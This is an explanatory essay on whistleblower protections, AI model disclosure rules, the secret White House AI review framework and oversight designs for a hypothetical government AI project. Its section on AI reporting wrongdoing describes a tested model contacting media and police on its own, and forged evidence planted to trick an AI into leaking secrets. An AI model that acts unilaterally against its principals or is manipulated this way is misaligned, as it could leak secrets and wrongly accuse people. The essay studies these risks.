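California's law gives better protection to a company safety researcher who thinks her employer is creating a catastrophic risk. It does not protect most of her colleagues, such as an engineer with no responsibility for safety, and it does not protect anyone who goes to a newspaper. A state also cannot authorize her to reveal federal secrets.

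The contractor law could matter more, because a government project would probably rely on AI companies. Contractors might be able to use it if the Department of Energy ran the project, but if the NSA did, they would have to rely on the weaker protections for intelligence employees. The law covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but Hastings-Woodhouse points out that an employee may be unable to show that a danger is specific when experts disagree about whether it exists. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That standard suits AI much better, provided that the report goes to a cleared overseer who can assess it.

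None of these laws makes it legal to tell the public about a classified project. But if officials act on the reports they receive under these laws, fewer people might feel they have to go public.

### Whether AI systems could report wrongdoing

If AI systems did most of a project's work, they would also encounter most of its wrongdoing. Kokotajlo says a tiny group would settle in private questions such as whether these systems should "whistleblow to the public and/or government."

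AI systems have already acted like whistleblowers in tests. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4 could contact the media and law enforcement on its own when testers gave it the necessary tools, evidence of serious wrongdoing and encouragement to act boldly.

The leading developers have since told their models not to report misconduct to outsiders without authorization. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude accepts in principle that an AI might report severe misconduct to outsiders after trying everything else. But it instructs Claude to rule this out for now, because Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly forbids the company's models to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality, and gives whistleblowing as an example.

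These are sensible rules for AI that millions of people use. If AI systems carried out ten million tasks a day and wrongly perceived a grave crime in one in every million, they would make ten false accusations daily. A foreign intelligence service could also plant forged evidence of a crime to trick an AI into releasing real secrets. An AI that sees only the files for one task, like a junior analyst, has trouble knowing what a document means.

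Refusing to help is much safer than telling outsiders, because it releases no secrets. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic itself, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Forethought recommends that AI research systems refuse to insert secret loyalties or to help anyone get around security. If such refusals were reliable, they would restore part of the check that is lost when AI replaces people.

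However, the project's leaders would decide how to train its AI. Anthropic's constitution covers its mainstream models but not every specialized one, so the public could not assume that a model built for a secret project would follow it. A model trained without these limits would do as it was told. Hastings-Woodhouse also thinks the project should train its models in a data center with no outside connection, where an AI could not easily contact a journalist. A better arrangement would let the AI report suspected crimes to an inspector general or an independent board, and give that body the means to verify that nobody had trained the AI to keep quiet.

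### Which secrets the public would need

A source could inform the public about an AI project without releasing anything that let others copy it. The most dangerous secret would be the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model.

| What a source might disclose | What citizens could judge from it | What a rival or a criminal could gain |
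|---|---|---|
| The project's existence and who runs it | Whether they want the government to build this | Confirmation of something foreign spies may already know |
| Rules for testing, pausing and using the AI | Whether anyone can stop the project, and who controls it | Usually little |
| Capabilities and safety findings | Whether the risk is acceptable | Knowledge of what is possible, and perhaps of weaknesses |
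| Training methods | Very little | A faster route to a similar system |
| Model weights | Almost nothing | The system itself |

Kokotajlo proposes that projects keep their weights secret but tell the public what their latest systems can do and publish the safety case, a document explaining why they believe the system does not endanger people. He once thought that openness would make rivals race harder, but now expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what is happening whether or not Americans do, as Stalin found out about the atomic bomb.

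His argument is strong for rules but weaker for capabilities. A foreign government may suspect that the United States has made a breakthrough but not be sure enough to spend a fortune matching it, and a public announcement would remove that doubt. Disclosing weaknesses also requires care. A source could reveal that a model helped testers attack a power grid without publishing how the attack worked, but this would still put other people at more risk than revealing only that nobody outside the project had reviewed the test.

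None of the moral tests would justify disclosing a model's weights. Releasing them would put a powerful system in the hands of people nobody had chosen, and nobody could undo the release.

### The White House framework

The U.S. government's recent secrecy about AI concerns the rules for reviewing private companies' models, not a government AI project, but it is still the best available evidence of how much the public could learn about one.

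The public knew from the start that the rules were coming. In May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI, and a draft leaked widely to the press. The draft would have created a framework for companies to give the government access to new models up to 90 days before wider release, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The order Trump signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days' access before companies give the model to other "trusted partners", and it expressly creates no mandatory licensing system, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The NSA director decides which models are covered, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

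The order classified the tests of a model's cyber capabilities and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework. On August 3 a White House official announced that the framework was complete but gave no details. The official said the administration would not necessarily share something with everyone just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft.

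The next day, officials went through the framework with invited companies, and reporters had an outline almost at once. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cited several sources who said the framework applied to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either phrase. It exempted open models, whose weights anyone can download, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported. During the 30-day review, companies would have to restrict their employees' access to a model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it.

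Those restrictions make sense as protection against theft. They would also reduce the number of employees who knew what an unreleased model could do, and the logs would help investigators find any who disclosed it.

Lawful requests for the text have produced much less. On August 7, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for records, and on September 1 it sued them. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) objects that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release their products and which customers get early access, without oversight from Congress or the public. The administration calls the framework voluntary, so "choosing" may be too strong, but nobody can tell how voluntary the framework is without reading it. A declaration that Protect Democracy (2026) filed with the suit quotes a warning that a process built on White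 House discretion could "harden into the permanent structure of frontier AI governance".

The two sides reached an agreement in September, and the group narrowed its request. On October 30 the government withheld everything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of 30 records, which run to 60 pages:

- the seven-page framework, dated July 31;
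- a seven-page draft of the executive order from May, which the government identified as the record on its legal authority;
- 28 emails and letters to AI companies, dated from June 25 to September 17, naming the trusted partners cleared to use a model before its release.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal. The government claims that release could gravely damage national security and relies partly on the exemption for classified records. If the framework was unclassified in early August, as the official's remark implied, someone has apparently classified at least part of it since. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by November 6.

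Some of the secrecy around the White House's AI review framework is easy to defend, because details of the tests could help someone plan a cyberattack. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, accepts this but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right also wants the framework published. Two Democratic senators have asked about the industry's influence on it, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that in mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether companies could share those models with foreign governments.

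The public thus learned more from anonymous sources in two days than from a lawsuit in two months, although the lawsuit did confirm that since June, before the framework was finished, officials had been telling companies whom they could give early access to. But the conditions for leaking were unusually favorable. The framework's existence and due date were public, several companies had read it, and the people who described it were probably not revealing classified information. None of these conditions would hold for a secret project. Even in this case, outsiders cannot check the sources' account against the text, and the framework's legal basis remains unknown.

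### Whether good oversight could make disclosure unnecessary

If a government planned a secret AI project carefully, insiders might have little reason to break the law. Hastings-Woodhouse describes what such a project would need but takes no position on whether it should exist.

Employees with a safety concern could take it to a panel of technical experts outside their chain of command, as engineers can at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A representative could speak for an employee who wanted to stay anonymous, and the panel would have to try to resolve the dispute, not just record it. Any member of the technical staff could order an immediate halt to a model's training if they suspected extreme and imminent danger, but a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people. A civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would make the final decision.

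Technical teams would have to present a safety case to the board and get a supermajority's approval before training a model, using it inside the project or giving it wider access. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe, and internal auditors would examine how the project managed that risk.

The power to halt training is the most valuable part of this plan. Thomas Drake could only complain about the NSA's programs, but an AI researcher with this power could prevent harm without telling any outsiders. Hastings-Woodhouse recognizes that someone might abuse it to sabotage the project, and requiring senior approval after about an hour is a reasonable safeguard.

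The project could bring in outside evaluators, whose careers would not depend on it. Kokotajlo suggests giving at least ten thousand external researchers monitored access to the models that companies use internally, and letting employees criticize the safety case in public without prior approval. That would leave very little to reveal through unauthorized disclosure, but a classified project seems very unlikely to agree to it. A few hundred cleared researchers would be more realistic. They would catch more technical mistakes than the project's own staff, but would have to keep what they learned secret.

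Cleared overseers can therefore make a project safer without making it accountable to the public. The board in this plan would be part of the project's leadership, and its members might approve a risk that most voters would refuse. The telephone-records program had overseers in all three branches of government, and they kept it secret. A board would also depend on what the teams told it, and a president could dismiss members who obstructed him, as Trump dismissed inspectors general in 2025.

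Publishing the rules would deal with much of this. Congress could create the board in a public statute, set out which decisions need its approval, and require it to announce each vote and any dismissal of a member, while keeping the technical evidence classified. Voters would then know that the project existed, roughly what it was for, and whether the people responsible for its safety had agreed to each step. Forethought similarly recommends building technical expertise in the legislature and setting rules for how governments may use AI. An employee who learned that managers had hidden a failed test could lawfully take the evidence to the board. If the president then removed the board, the employee might again have only the press to turn to, but the public would already know that something had gone wrong.
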